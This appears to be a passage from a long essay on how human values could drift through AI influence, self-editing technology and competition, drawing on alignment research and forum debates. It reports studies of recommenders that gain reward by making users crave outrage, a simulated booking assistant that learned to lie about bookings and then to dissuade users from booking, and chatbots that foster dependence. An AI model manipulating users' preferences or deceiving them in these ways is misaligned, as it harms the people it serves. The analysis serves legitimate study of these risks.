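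There is even less evidence on long-term use of AI. In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed nearly 1,000 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. At the end, those who used it most each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use as well as the other way round. Someone who comes to depend on a chatbot wants something they didn't want before, and a developer who rewards a chatbot for frequent use would be rewarding it for that dependence.

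### Penalising unnatural change

If a system gains reward by changing what people want, one remedy is to penalise those changes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues rewarded their simulated recommender for current engagement, and also for choices that suited the tastes users had at the start and the tastes they would have developed "naturally". They estimated natural tastes by predicting how users' tastes would change if a recommender showed them items at random.

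The penalty worked well in the simulation. Judged by readers' original tastes, the value of the far-sighted recommender's choices rose from −0.08 to 6.21, and judged by their natural tastes, it rose from −1.09 to 4.57. But engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, and a drop of about 30% would be hard for a company that sells advertising to accept.

Forecasting is harder because real developers can't see people's preferences and would have to infer them from past choices. The researchers' model, trained on such data, scored the manipulative recommender's choices at 2.05 by readers' natural tastes, although the true score was −1.09. It still ranked the penalised recommender above the manipulative one, but a company using it to check a single system might have approved one that was harming its readers.

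Even a perfect forecast of how people would change naturally wouldn't show whether that change is good. If Maria would have calmed down by herself, she benefits from a feed that keeps her close to the forecast. The same feed wouldn't benefit a reader who would have grown more bitter on her own, and a system that helped her become less bitter would be penalised. A random feed is also an odd baseline for natural change, because reading random articles for a month would affect people too.

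### Removing the reason to influence

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes letting the system ignore its influence on people instead of penalising it for that influence. The paper divides the world into ordinary parts, which the system may use to reach its goal, and "delicate" parts, such as preferences, where good outcomes are hard to define and deliberate influence is dangerous. During training, the system's actions are scored as if the delicate parts followed the course they would have taken without its influence.

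Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. Someone is blocking the short path, which runs beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10 points. Farquhar and colleagues' agent calculates as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does. Pushing therefore gains it nothing, and it takes the long way round for 1 point. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path.

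For Maria's feed, the method calculates each day's score for a reader who stays calm. Outrage would then earn 0 every day, so the feed would gain nothing by making her crave it. Unlike the penalty, this method doesn't punish the feed if her tastes change for other reasons, and the feed can adapt to them when they do.

But the method removes only the system's incentive to change people, so the system can still change them as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues say the method is safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They think political beliefs might be stable in this sense, since most people can think for themselves while others pull them in many directions. However, they add that the most interesting content for a person with certain views may also be what would radicalise them, and a feed designed only to interest them would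 show it.

Their own test simulated what happens without stability, with users becoming more interested in whatever they saw. The method slowed the drift in preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed users the same topics again and again.

This remedy therefore assumes an answer to part of the question it is meant to help with. Removing the aim of changing human values protects them if they are hard to change by accident. The long-term panels give some evidence that they are, but only in a world without strong optimisers. The experiment in which three chatbots briefly shifted people's priorities as a side effect suggests that a more capable system could have larger side effects.

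### No credit for altered values

A third remedy is to have the system judge every possible future by the values people hold before it acts. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposes this in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) to replace his 2001 proposal that AI systems should learn to recognise human happiness from faces and voices and use it as their reward. He accepts that the earlier design could lead a system to alter people so that they show more happiness.

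The system builds a detailed model of each person as they are now. It then lets these models explore a simulation of the future in question, and each model scores that future between 0 and 1. The system bases its actions on the average score. Only people who exist at the time of the decision are counted, so the system can't raise the average by creating new people who are easy to please. Anyone it expects to be dead counts as 0, so getting rid of discontented people wouldn't raise the average either.

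A system that judged outcomes by present values would hold the world to them for ever, which Hibbard thinks would be a catastrophe. He asks whether we would want our own world run by the prejudices of past centuries, and concludes that the system must keep relearning what people value. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, agree that AI systems should adapt as values evolve. But updating would again let a system raise its scores by changing people, because the people it changed today could score it highly after the next update.

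Hibbard closes it with an extra condition. The system compares how people rated its results by the values they held before it acted with how later people rate the same results. In simplified form:

credit = the earlier people's rating, if later people rate the results no higher; otherwise 0

The feed that made Maria crave outrage receives no reward under this rule. She rated those days 0 beforehand and 2 afterwards, and the rise shows that her preferences changed.

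But good influence often has the same effect. A child who complains about piano lessons may be grateful for them at thirty. Hibbard expects advanced AI to reduce poverty and improve education, and people's values to change as a result. If better-educated people then appreciated their schooling more than their earlier selves had, the system would get no credit for it under his rule. He offers looser versions that add up the differences between ratings over time, so a fall at one point can offset a rise at another, but a lasting increase in appreciation would still violate them.

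If later approval can cancel all of a system's credit, the rule could also give the system an incentive to stop people from growing fonder of what it has done. The rule would not catch a system that made Derek a poet, because it allows changes that leave people less satisfied. Hibbard acknowledges that his whole design is complex and likely to contain errors, and he sees little prospect of proving that it would behave ethically.

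All three remedies are meant to distinguish good influence from bad by comparing scores or preferences at different times. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that it is unclear what alignment with someone's preferences means once those preferences change, and that AI systems should instead meet the standards of a good assistant. We already judge teachers and doctors partly by such standards. A teacher may change what a pupil cares about, but not by lying or making the pupil dependent on her.

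Such standards can forbid certain methods without saying which preferences Maria ought to end up with. People would still have to agree on the standards, and developers would have to train systems to follow them even when breaking them would raise the score, which can be hard. When Williams and colleagues used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the simulated booking assistant's training data, the assistant no longer learned to lie about bookings but instead learned to steer users away from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

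## Changes that people choose for themselves

Human values could change a lot even if nobody manipulated anyone. People already change some of their own wants on purpose, for example by taking a drug that makes them less hungry. A superintelligence that only did what people asked could give them much stronger tools for doing this. If each generation used those tools to make changes it approved of, later generations could end up caring about very little that people care about today.

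### Tools that change wants

Weight-loss drugs are the most familiar of these tools. In a 2017 trial led by the psychologist John Blundell, 30 people with obesity took semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic and Wegovy, for twelve weeks and a placebo for another twelve. When they could eat as much as they liked, they ate 24% less on the drug than on the placebo, and reported less hunger and fewer cravings. In a 2025 trial of 48 people with an alcohol problem who were not seeking treatment, semaglutide also reduced cravings for alcohol.

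Other drugs create wants. Some treatments for Parkinson's disease imitate dopamine, a chemical the brain uses to signal reward. When Daniel Weintraub and colleagues assessed 3,090 patients, 17% of those taking these drugs had a compulsion such as gambling, shopping or binge eating, compared with 7% of the others.

Electrical stimulation of the brain can also change a person's tastes. In 2014 Dutch researchers described a man who had electrodes in his brain to treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. Some months after treatment began, he developed a passion for the singer Johnny Cash and lost interest in other music. Whenever the batteries ran down, he went back to the Rolling Stones and his other old favourites.

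These effects fall far short of rewriting values. Semaglutide weakens an appetite, and most people who take it already wanted to eat less. Compulsive gamblers usually still care about their families, which is partly why the compulsion distresses them. The man with the electrodes acquired a taste his doctors had not intended. No drug or device can reliably make someone care about strangers, or stop caring about his father, and leave the rest of his mind as it was.

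Genetic changes would be slower but would last. Twin studies suggest that genes explain part of the difference between people's values, so parents could in principle influence a child's values by choosing among embryos. Suppose a score based on DNA predicted 2% of the differences between people in benevolence. If parents picked the highest-scoring of ten embryos, the expected gain would be:

expected best of 10 × √(0.02 ÷ 2) = 1.54 × 0.1 ≈ 0.15 standard deviations

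The formula halves the 2% because embryos from the same parents differ less than strangers do. Nobody would notice a gain that small in one child. But if every family did the same for ten generations, and the score kept working, the average would rise by about 1.5 standard deviations. A typical person would then be more benevolent than 93% of people today.

Gene editing could be faster, and doctors can already correct some single genes that cause disease. But character depends on thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect, and researchers have identified only some of them.

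A whole-brain emulation is a working copy of a particular human mind, run on a computer. It would be easier to change than a living brain, because someone could edit a copy, watch how it behaved and go back to the original if the edit went wrong. Nobody has emulated a human brain. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

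### The protection that shared genes have given

Until now, each generation has started life with nearly the same genes as the one before. The researcher Katja Grace calls this a safety net. However a society changed its values, its children were still born with much the same likes and aversions, so people could not erode what is most basic to being human.

The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, show how inherited drives act as a safety net against changes in values. They had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have almost none today. They could teach their ideal to converts, but everyone else's children still inherited a sex drive. A community that could edit genes could pass its ideal to its children genetically, before birth.

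Grace expects new technology to undo what has kept human values stable. More control over children's genes could change values very fast, even though it would let parents have children who resembled them more closely, because parents want other things for their children too. They might decide, for example, that a child would be better off with a stronger work ethic and without their own weakness for fudge. Values could also change by accident, if a gene that made people work harder made them enjoy company less. Grace expects competition to change the values of emulations as well, since it would favour the more useful ones, and many edits that made an emulation more useful to somebody else would alter its values.

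### Steps that everyone approves

In February 2026 Roger Dearnaley, an independent alignment researcher, set out how values might change once this protection was gone. He starts with what most people would count as success, a superintelligence that wants whatever humans want. With its help, people learn to edit their own wants, and they do so because most of them would like to change some things about human nature. The superintelligence then serves the new wants, including any wish for further edits.

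Dearnaley compares this to a self-driving car that steers in whatever direction a weather vane on its front points. The car's own movement affects that direction.

The first edits might well be good. Dearnaley thinks that most people would vote to remove genes that cause psychopathy, if researchers found them, and he would probably agree. He also suggests an edit to make people less inclined to dehumanise an enemy, since doing so makes war easier. But each edit slightly changes the people who decide on the next one.

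Suppose Maria takes a drug that eases her guilt when she misses a Sunday with her father. It works well, and she visits as often as before. Her daughter remembers how much that guilt used to hurt, and has her own children edited so that they will never feel it. They love their parents but find visits a chore, and they choose to have children who need less company. A few generations later, neither the fathers nor anyone else in the family minds if a father eats alone. Maria would be horrified by this result, even though everyone in the family made a considered choice.

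Dearnaley argues that this could happen to human values as a whole. A majority might approve of each step after careful reflection, while the people at the start would reject the final values even if they fully understood them. This resembles the case of Gandhi's pills, except that no single person goes through all the changes. Reflective endorsement therefore can't clearly settle whether a long series of changes is acceptable until somebody decides whose endorsement counts.

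Values in such a loop could settle down, keep moving in one direction, as when people compete to be the most devout, or swing back and forth like fashions. Dearnaley suspects they would wander without returning until they reached a state they could not leave. He puts the chance of an outcome like this at roughly 50%, a personal judgement not based on a model or data. He would worry less if humanity were already spreading to other stars, because different groups would then change in different directions and each thing he values might survive in some group.

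### Would people or their AI systems stop it?

One critic replied that Dearnaley had confused changes in instrumental values with changes in terminal values. Someone who wants all people to flourish, but thinks that members of some group are less than human, may meet them and start caring about their flourishing too. On the critic's account, this person's instrumental values have improved because he has learned a fact. The critic argued that new facts cannot change terminal values, since no fact can by itself establish what someone should want. The critic concluded that a change in terminal values is almost certainly bad, and that people who see this will refuse it.

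Dearnaley answered that humans do not protect their terminal values the way an ideally rational agent would. He pointed to semaglutide, which people buy to weaken a drive. The critic seems right that this is an ordinary trade of one good for another, because hardly anyone values hunger for its own sake. Dearnaley's better example is that many religious people want to become better believers. Someone who prays to love his enemies is asking for a terminal value he doesn't yet have.

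Facts can also lead people to question a terminal value. Maria might learn that humans care more about relatives than about strangers because relatives share many of their genes. This might persuade her that strangers deserve as much concern as her father, though it does not refute her love for him. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, count arguments from the evolutionary origins of values among the best empirical arguments for changing them. The philosopher Sharon Street holds that natural selection has deeply influenced what humans value. If she is right, someone who gives up one value because of its origins could find similar reasons to give up many others.

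The critic's remedy was to fix terminal values as soon as superintelligence arrives. But the philosopher Will MacAskill argued in a 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin that fixing today's best guesses forever could lock in errors that nobody can see yet.

The critic also thought that an aligned superintelligence would foresee the problem and would not let the future turn into a random jumble of values. At the very least, it could cure some diseases, prevent anyone from building another superintelligence and switch itself off. Another reader argued similarly that an aligned system would know how poorly people understand what they want and would not simply do whatever they currently said.

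A system that could foresee how people will change would also need a reason to act on that foresight. By Dearnaley's definition, a system aligned with the people of 2100 serves their wishes. If they are content with what they have become, it has no reason to interfere just because they would horrify people in 2030. He compares a system that still serves the people of 2030 to a company that still makes products in the style of fifty years ago.

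The reply is stronger at the beginning of the process, because the first aligned system would serve people who had not yet edited themselves. If those people would hate the eventual result, warning them would be part of doing what they want. Dearnaley accepts that the problem can probably be solved if people think about it in advance, but he worries that before they do, they will settle the system's aims in a way that makes it agree to each new change.

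A third reader asked why values would keep changing, since people who edit themselves only to remove conflicts in their moral views should stop once no conflicts remain. Dearnaley replied that values also change through fashion. If loving blue cheese came into fashion, people might have themselves and their children edited to adore it. The fashion would pass without editing, but an edited love of blue cheese would last until somebody overwrote it. The same could happen with how much people care about animals or how faithful they are to their partners.

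### Drift with and without a pull

Whether small changes add up to a large one depends mostly on whether anything pulls values back. We can picture a society's values as a point on a map, where similar sets of values lie close together. Suppose nothing pulls the point back, and each edit moves it 1 unit in a random direction. Many of the edits partly cancel out, so the typical distance from the start after n edits is only √n units, or 100 units after 10,000 edits.

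Now add a pull that removes 2% of the distance from the start at each step. On average:

new distance² = 0.98² × old distance² + 1

The distance stops growing when the pull removes as much as each new step adds. This happens when distance² is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.98²), or about 25, so the values stay about 5 units from the start, however many steps follow.

But edits may not be random. If edits that please employers are always slightly more popular, each step will lean towards what employers want. The table gives typical distances after 10,000 steps, first without a lean and then with a lean of 0.1 units per step.

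| Pull towards the start at each step | Random steps | Random steps with a lean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,005 |
| 0.1% | 22 | 102 |
| 2% | 5 | 7 |

Without a pull, a small steady lean takes values ten times as far as chance does. A pull of 2% nearly cancels its effect.

Slowing the changes down is much less effective. If every step were half as long, values with no pull or lean would be 50 units away after 10,000 steps and would still reach 100 units after 40,000. Dearnaley makes the same point about having AI systems follow an average of people's values over recent decades. That average changes as people's values change, so following it delays the drift without reversing it.

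He also suggests that the space of possible values has about a billion dimensions, one for each detail in which they can differ. Having so many dimensions makes an accidental return to the starting values very unlikely, but it does not increase the distance from them. It also means that each value changes very little. If caring for one's children were one of the dimensions, 10,000 steps in random directions would typically move it by only 0.003 units. In practice, people would probably edit the things they notice and care about. If all the steps fell on the same hundred values, each value would typically move by 10 units.

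Some of this distance may not matter. In a discussion of drift with Armstrong, who proposed the ten-minute conversation, one participant said that he valued nature, literature and democracy but would not mind if his descendants had replaced them with something incomprehensible, as long as they were happy and suffered little. Armstrong suggested measuring distance by what a change would cost:

distance from U to V = how good a world optimised for U is, by U's standards − how good a world optimised for V is, by U's standards

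If Maria rates a world run on her own values at 100, a similar one full of blue cheese at 99, and one where nobody cares about their parents at 40, the distances from the first world are 1 and 60. Armstrong admitted that people's values are not precise enough for this formula. But it shows why counting changes is a poor way to judge how bad they are.

### What could supply the pull

At present, shared genes and people's tendency to drift back to settled dispositions help keep human values stable. Some of today's tools for changing ourselves leave that tendency in place. In one large trial, people who stopped taking semaglutide regained two-thirds of the weight they had lost within a year. A heritable genetic edit would not tend to fade in this way. This is a reason to prefer treatments that wear off, at least until people have seen what a change does to them.

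People might also keep some of their existing values for practical reasons. Dearnaley notes that humans who could still live as hunter-gatherers would be more likely to survive the collapse of civilisation. Many human instincts are adaptations to that life, so a cautious society might keep them. He does not rely heavily on this argument, because people could meet the same need by changing their values with a drug that lasted a month at a time and would wear off if supplies ran out.

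Another possibility is to build the pull into the AI system. Dearnaley's December 2025 essay *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* proposes defining "human values" in terms of humans' evolved psychology. An earlier, more detailed version of the idea gives full weight to a change in human nature only if the changed people could have survived and competed in some natural environment with Stone Age tools. Simply removing the genes for psychopathy would fail this test, because psychopaths could prosper again in a population that had no defences against them. Making people quick to recognise and shun psychopaths might pass.

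This would prevent some of the stranger changes in values, but the test measures fitness, which is not what people care about. A change that made everyone more suspicious and ruthless might pass easily, while one that made them kinder to strangers might fail.

A more direct approach would penalise the system for letting values move too far from what they were before superintelligence. Dearnaley finds this presumptuous, because the first generation would keep a veto over its descendants long after its death. The penalty would also preserve that generation's prejudices.

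### What people would want if they knew more

Reflection might be a better pull on values than genes or a penalty, since it could draw them towards what people would want after careful thought, wherever they started. The best-known proposal of this kind is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), in which an AI system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had grown up together for longer. The system would then act on the wishes that these imagined people shared.

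In the earlier example, Maria wants to bring her father soup because she does not know that the salt is harming him. If she knew, she would want to bring something else, so the system would help her do that. Here the extrapolation changes only a means to an end.

Extrapolation gets harder when it changes the person. Maria wishes she were more patient, and a more patient Maria might choose a different job and other friends. The condition about growing up together is harder still, because it requires forecasting how billions of people would influence one another over many years. Dearnaley doubts that anyone could do this. Small errors grow quickly, as they do in weather forecasts, and the system would also have to predict what superintelligences would discover.

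"Coherent" refers to agreement among the imagined people. According to LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the system would repeat its prediction for humanity as a whole and look for the desires that converge. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* objects that nobody can be sure the process would converge, or that it would have only one possible end point.

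Yudkowsky did not intend the procedure to be permanent. He wrote in a mailing list message that extrapolated humankind might choose to change it, or to write something other than an AI system. He had also revised his thinking within two days of writing the paper, though he said the text was not far off.

*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a large random pattern in a mathematical game will eventually die out. More knowledge and faster thinking might give the hunter-gatherer the scientist's interests. But so many other lives would also be open to him that his present wishes seem to give little indication of which one he "really" wants.

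### Where reflection stops

Armstrong objected more generally that many procedures for finding people's true values depend more on when they stop than on where they start. People who pursue pleasure may stop changing once they are too blissful to want anything else. Emulations that hand over one mental task after another to more efficient software may stop when there is nobody left to change anything. Coherent extrapolated volition stops when the imagined people see no further reason to change. In each case, the test for stopping depends only on the final state, regardless of how far it is from the beginning.

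He illustrated this with a game for two players. In one version, each player names a number from 0 to 100, both receive the lower number in euros, and whoever named the lower number gets 2 euros more. They both start at 100 and take turns revising their numbers. The first player drops to 99 and gets 101 euros instead of 100. That leaves the second player with 99, so she drops to 98 and gets 100. They keep undercutting each other until one is at 0 and gets 2 euros, and the other is at 1 and gets nothing. Each step leaves the player who takes it better off, and the game stops when neither wants to move.

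Armstrong considered three remedies:

- penalise the procedure for ending far from where it started
- remove any power the AI system has to steer the result
- restrict the methods it may use, for example to relaxed conversation

Armstrong doubted that the third would work, because "coercion" and "relaxed conversation" are hard to define, and a conversation that is harmless between humans might be harmful with a superintelligence. He planned to rely mainly on the first two. In terms of the earlier table, removing the system's power to steer takes away the lean, which reduces the distance from 1,005 to 100. He acknowledged that this still leaves a random walk. The penalty adds the pull, which reduces the distance to 5.

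A commenter replied that stopping is not what makes these outcomes bad, since a future that alternated forever between blissful stupor and mindless efficiency would never stop and would be about as bad as either. The commenter is right about the outcomes, but Armstrong's point was about the procedure, which can lead to one of them without warning.

The commenter also asked why we should refuse to adopt values very different from our present ones if they are morally better. Many people would want to act on the moral truth even if it were nothing like their present views. Armstrong answered that if the new values are good, we should be able to tell now that they are at least acceptable. Tying the procedure to present values would then do little harm, and it would help a lot if the new values turned out to be bad. He seems too confident that it would do little harm, because a defender of slavery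 in 1700 might have found a world without slavery unacceptable.

### Whether reflection would bring people together

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, considers several reasons to expect that careful thought would lead everyone to the same values, and finds them weak.

Much moral disagreement comes from disagreement about facts. Two people may differ over legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. AI advisers could resolve many such disputes and correct mistakes in reasoning. People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are valuable.

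Forethought replies that these things are useful for almost any goal, so agreement on them may not last once everyone has plenty. Suppose one person thinks the best life has the most pleasure, and another thinks it satisfies the most preferences. Today both would start by curing the same diseases. With much more power to shape lives, the first might aim for constant bliss with hardly any preferences, which the second would consider a disaster.

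People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so their values could be similar now and still diverge widely after much more of it, just as two walkers who set off in different directions are close together at first. Some people might edit themselves, become emulations or take advice from AI systems with very different characters, which could make their values diverge further.

Even broad agreement could leave a lot undecided. Forethought points out that two people who both became classical utilitarians, wanting as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, would still have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences contain the most of it, and what kinds of brains or computers produce those experiences most efficiently. They may also disagree about how to reflect, such as how much weight to give a strong intuition that conflicts with a simple theory. If no moral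 facts exist apart from what people value, Forethought sees no reason to expect different starting points to lead to the same answers.

There is a better case for convergence in how people reflect. One writer on AI alignment argues that any learning system that can acquire values will test each new value against those it already has, and revise or reject the new value if they conflict. This seems plausible, but two people using the same method can reach different conclusions if they start with different values.

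Shared evolution might produce agreement on some questions. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* describes human moral intuitions as a partial ranking of outcomes. These intuitions are clear on whether an AI system should kill everyone, and they favour fairness. They provide little guidance on matters far from the life humans evolved for, so many different complete rankings are compatible with them.

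Forethought asks whether people would agree closely enough to bring about a nearly ideal future, which is much more agreement than stability requires. Reflection could limit how far values drift, even without leading everyone to the same values, if people who reflect in different ways would all rule out certain outcomes, such as a world where nobody cares about anyone else. Dearnaley's argument is still a problem for this, because people who had edited themselves might rule out different outcomes when they reflected.

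People would also have to act on the results of their reflection. Forethought suspects that most people today would reject deferring to an idealised version of themselves, or see that version as alien. In its example, a man buying a birthday present for his partner suspects that after countless years of ethical thought he would no longer put his partner's interests above anyone else's, but he would probably buy the present anyway.

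## Competition that decides which values survive

Generational replacement can change a population's values without anyone changing their mind. If people with certain values have more children, win more wars or earn more money than others, and pass their values on, those values become more common. This is selection, an optimisation process without a planner, and it pushes a population towards the values of the groups that grow or win, whether or not anyone likes the result.

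Selection has worked against the celibate Shakers and in favour of the Amish, a Christian group that keeps apart from much of modern life. The Amish grew from roughly 5,000 people in 1920 to about 400,000 in 2024, mainly because Amish couples have large families and most of the children join the church as adults. If their numbers doubled every 20 years, they would number about 400 million in two centuries, more than the present population of the United States. Growth will probably slow long before then, as land runs short and more children leave. But Amish growth could still make American values much more traditional without anyone outside the church changing their mind.

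### How quickly a small advantage wins

Suppose one type of person grows 1% faster per generation than its rival, and starts out outnumbered a thousand to one. Each generation multiplies the ratio between the two types by 1.01. For the faster type to outnumber its rival a thousand to one, the ratio has to grow a millionfold:

generations needed = ln(1,000,000) ÷ ln(1.01) ≈ 1,390

The table shows how long this takes for humans, at 25 years per generation, and for digital minds copied once a day.

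| Growth advantage per generation | Generations | Humans | Digital minds copied daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13,800 | 345,000 years | 38 years |
| 1% | 1,390 | 35,000 years | 3.8 years |
| 10% | 145 | 3,600 years | 5 months |

With a 1% advantage, the faster type needs about 470 generations to reach a tenth of the population, and then about 440 more to reach nine-tenths. Most of the visible change happens in those 440 generations, which would take humans 11,000 years but digital minds copied daily less than 15 months. A society of digital minds might therefore have little time to notice the change and decide how to respond.

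The calculation assumes that the advantage lasts and that each type passes on its values faithfully. If 1% of each new generation of the faster type adopted the rival's values, and nobody moved the other way, its growth relative to the rival would be 1.01 × 0.99 = 0.9999, and its share would slowly shrink. Human parents pass on their values unreliably, which helps explain why selection has acted so weakly on human values. Exact copies of a digital mind would start with the same values, so even a small advantage could add up.

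### How farming spread

Garfinkel's example of a change nobody decided on was the spread of farming. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, the researcher Guive Assadi attributes it to competition. Farming produces more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so it supports more people. When growing populations fought over land, farmers tended to win because there were more of them. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming.

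Farmers could win these contests even if their lives were worse. If a valley can feed 50 foragers or 1,000 farmers, the farmers can be shorter and sicker and still drive the foragers out. Early farmers do seem to have been less healthy. In his essay *The Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race*, the scientist Jared Diamond described skeletons from Dickson Mounds, a burial site in Illinois. After the community took up intensive maize farming, defects in tooth enamel, a sign of poor childhood nutrition, became nearly 50% more common, and bone damage from infectious disease tripled.

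Archaeologists disagree about how to interpret such bones. A person who dies quickly from an infection leaves an undamaged skeleton, so a damaged one may belong to someone strong enough to survive for years. Height is easier to interpret if researchers can allow for genes. In 2022 a team led by Stephanie Marciniak compared the heights of 167 ancient European skeletons with the heights their DNA predicted. Relative to that prediction, early farmers were almost 4 cm shorter than the hunter-gatherers before them, which suggests more hunger or illness in childhood.

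Assadi thinks most people would probably not have chosen to destroy the hunter-gatherer way of life if they had been able to choose. Nobody can check this, and some foragers may have gladly taken up farming because it fed more of their children. But no one could have made the choice for humanity, since Stone Age people could not coordinate across continents.

Farming is a practice rather than a value, so a forager who became a farmer could go on caring about the same things. But there is some evidence that values changed too. In 1959 the anthropologists Herbert Barry, Irvin Child and Margaret Bacon compared how dozens of societies brought up children. Those that stored a lot of food, as farmers and herders do, tended to stress obedience and responsibility, while hunting and fishing societies tended to stress independence and achievement. This may be because obedient societies outgrew others,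 or because parents prepared children for the lives they expected them to lead. So the spread of farming is good evidence that competition can impose a way of life, but weaker evidence that it can replace what people care about for its own sake.

### Minds that can be copied

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described two ways that competition between digital minds could remove most of what makes life worthwhile. In the first, emulations hand over their mental tasks to software, as in Armstrong's example, because they compete for work and the software is better at it. Eventually the economy may consist of very capable systems that have no conscious experiences.

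In the second, the minds stay conscious but stop doing anything for fun. Bostrom suggests that humans evolved a taste for music, humour and play partly because skill at them shows others that one is healthy and clever. If digital minds could find a more efficient way to prove their abilities, those that still spent time on jokes and dancing would lose out to those that only worked. Bostrom presents these as possibilities to guard against and does not claim that either is likely.

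The economist Robin Hanson describes a similar world in much more detail in *The Age of Em* (2016). He assumes that people learn to emulate brains before they can build equally capable AI in any other way. Employers could then copy the best worker in any field as often as they liked, and wages would fall to roughly the cost of running an emulation. Hanson expects most emulations to be copies of fewer than a thousand humans, chosen because they work exceptionally well. He expects them to work most of the time, but thinks most would find their lives worth living.

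In Hanson's world, the population's values can change without anyone editing a mind, even if every emulation has the same values as the person it came from. Choosing a thousand people out of eight billion means keeping one in eight million, which is about 23 bits of optimisation in the sense explained earlier. If the best workers care unusually strongly about work and unusually little about long lunches with friends, so will nearly the whole population.

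Emulations would still have new experiences, which could change their values. Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes a way to prevent this. A group of emulations could be copied from one saved version whose loyalties had passed extensive tests. The copies would agree to be deleted after a limited time, before their values had changed much, and new copies of the saved version would replace them.

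Such a group could keep its shared goals stable for a long time and might outcompete groups whose members distrusted one another. But only minds that had little objection to being deleted could form it. Most people don't want to die, so even a method of protecting values from drift could favour minds that lack one of the strongest human concerns.

These scenarios depend on technology that doesn't exist, and emulations may never be the cheapest kind of worker. The same pressure could act on other AI systems if they run businesses and help design their successors. Those systems might not start with human values. If they don't, competition would determine how much influence human values have, as well as which human values spread.

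### Assadi's three barriers

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The difference from what people would have chosen has to be large and lasting. Ordinary competition between companies or politicians doesn't count if people set it up for a purpose, and neither does a compromise that leaves everyone slightly dissatisfied. An evolutionary future need not be bad.

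Competition could produce such a future in two ways. It could keep everyone stuck in practices they dislike, as when each country arms itself because the others do. Or it could change what the people and minds in charge want, so that they would choose something else even if they later gained control of events. Only the second would disrupt human values, since the first would leave them intact but without much influence.

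Life in rich countries may make competition look weaker than it will be in the long run. Many countries restrict nuclear power more strictly than fossil fuels, although Assadi notes that nuclear power is generally safer and that looser rules could make these countries more competitive. They can make such choices because they are far from poverty. He adds that technology has lately changed too quickly for selection to produce the institutions that best suit it. If growth eventually hits a limit, population could catch up with wealth, and selection would have much longer to act under each set of conditions.

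He considers three things that could stop it, starting with a world government. Such a government could ban practices that give an advantage but lead to outcomes nobody wants, such as copying only workers who never rest. States might form one voluntarily, or one country might conquer the others after its economy pulled far ahead. But a world government could also become a tyranny, and people would have no other country to escape to. It would also have to last, because even if it broke up after a million years, competition could still shape most of the remaining future.

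Strong coordination could have the same effect without a central power. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, prevented overfishing by dividing the water into numbered places and drawing lots for where each would start. Every day they moved along one place, and they enforced the system themselves.

Coordination is much harder when the parties can't see what others are doing or trust them to keep a promise. Suppose two countries agree that the stronger one would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and consider giving it 60% of the disputed land. The weaker country may refuse because the land would strengthen its rival, which could then demand more. Assadi discusses machines that both sides might build together to enforce a treaty, but both would have to trust the software. The winning program in a 2015 programming contest looked like an innocent check on nuclear warheads but secretly accepted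 fakes.

Coordination may also be possible only for a limited time. Hanson argues in *Biting Evolution Bullets* that it has to happen before varied groups of settlers start leaving through space at high speed. While the home system is still growing quickly, it could send richer and more advanced forces to catch up with anyone who broke the rules. Once its growth slows, it could no longer threaten them.

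The third barrier is a strong advantage for defenders. People who are safe from attack can live as they like, even if other ways of living are more productive. The Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean remained hunter-gatherers long after farmers had taken over the mainland, because early farmers could not reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will make travel between groups of galaxies impossible, which might protect whatever values exist in each group by then.

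Assadi combines the three barriers into a lower bound. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of them, its probability must be at least the probability that all three are missing:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

He does not put numbers on these. The figures below are purely illustrative.

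| View of the barriers | No world government | No strong coordination | No defensive advantage | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3% |
| Unsure | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 18% |
| Doubtful | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 65% |

Someone equally confident in all three barriers would have to give each one at least a 79% chance of existing if the earlier ones fail to bring the bound below 1%. This supports Assadi's conclusion that it would be a mistake to dismiss an evolutionary future. The figures assume that humanity survives and that no AI system seizes power first. A 10% chance that at least one of these assumptions is false would lower the 18% to about 16%.

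The bound holds only if competition without barriers leads to a future that nobody would have chosen. If the chance of that is 50%, the unsure reader's 18% becomes 9%. But a barrier could exist and still fail, for example if a world government did nothing about the problem. That possibility would push the total back up.

### Copying the winning strategy

The main reply to all this is that competition selects for behaviour, and agents with very different values can behave in the same way. If working hard and expanding quickly wins, an agent that wants to fill the universe with happy people can do both first and make people happy later. Assadi traces this reply to Shulman and the researcher Paul Christiano.

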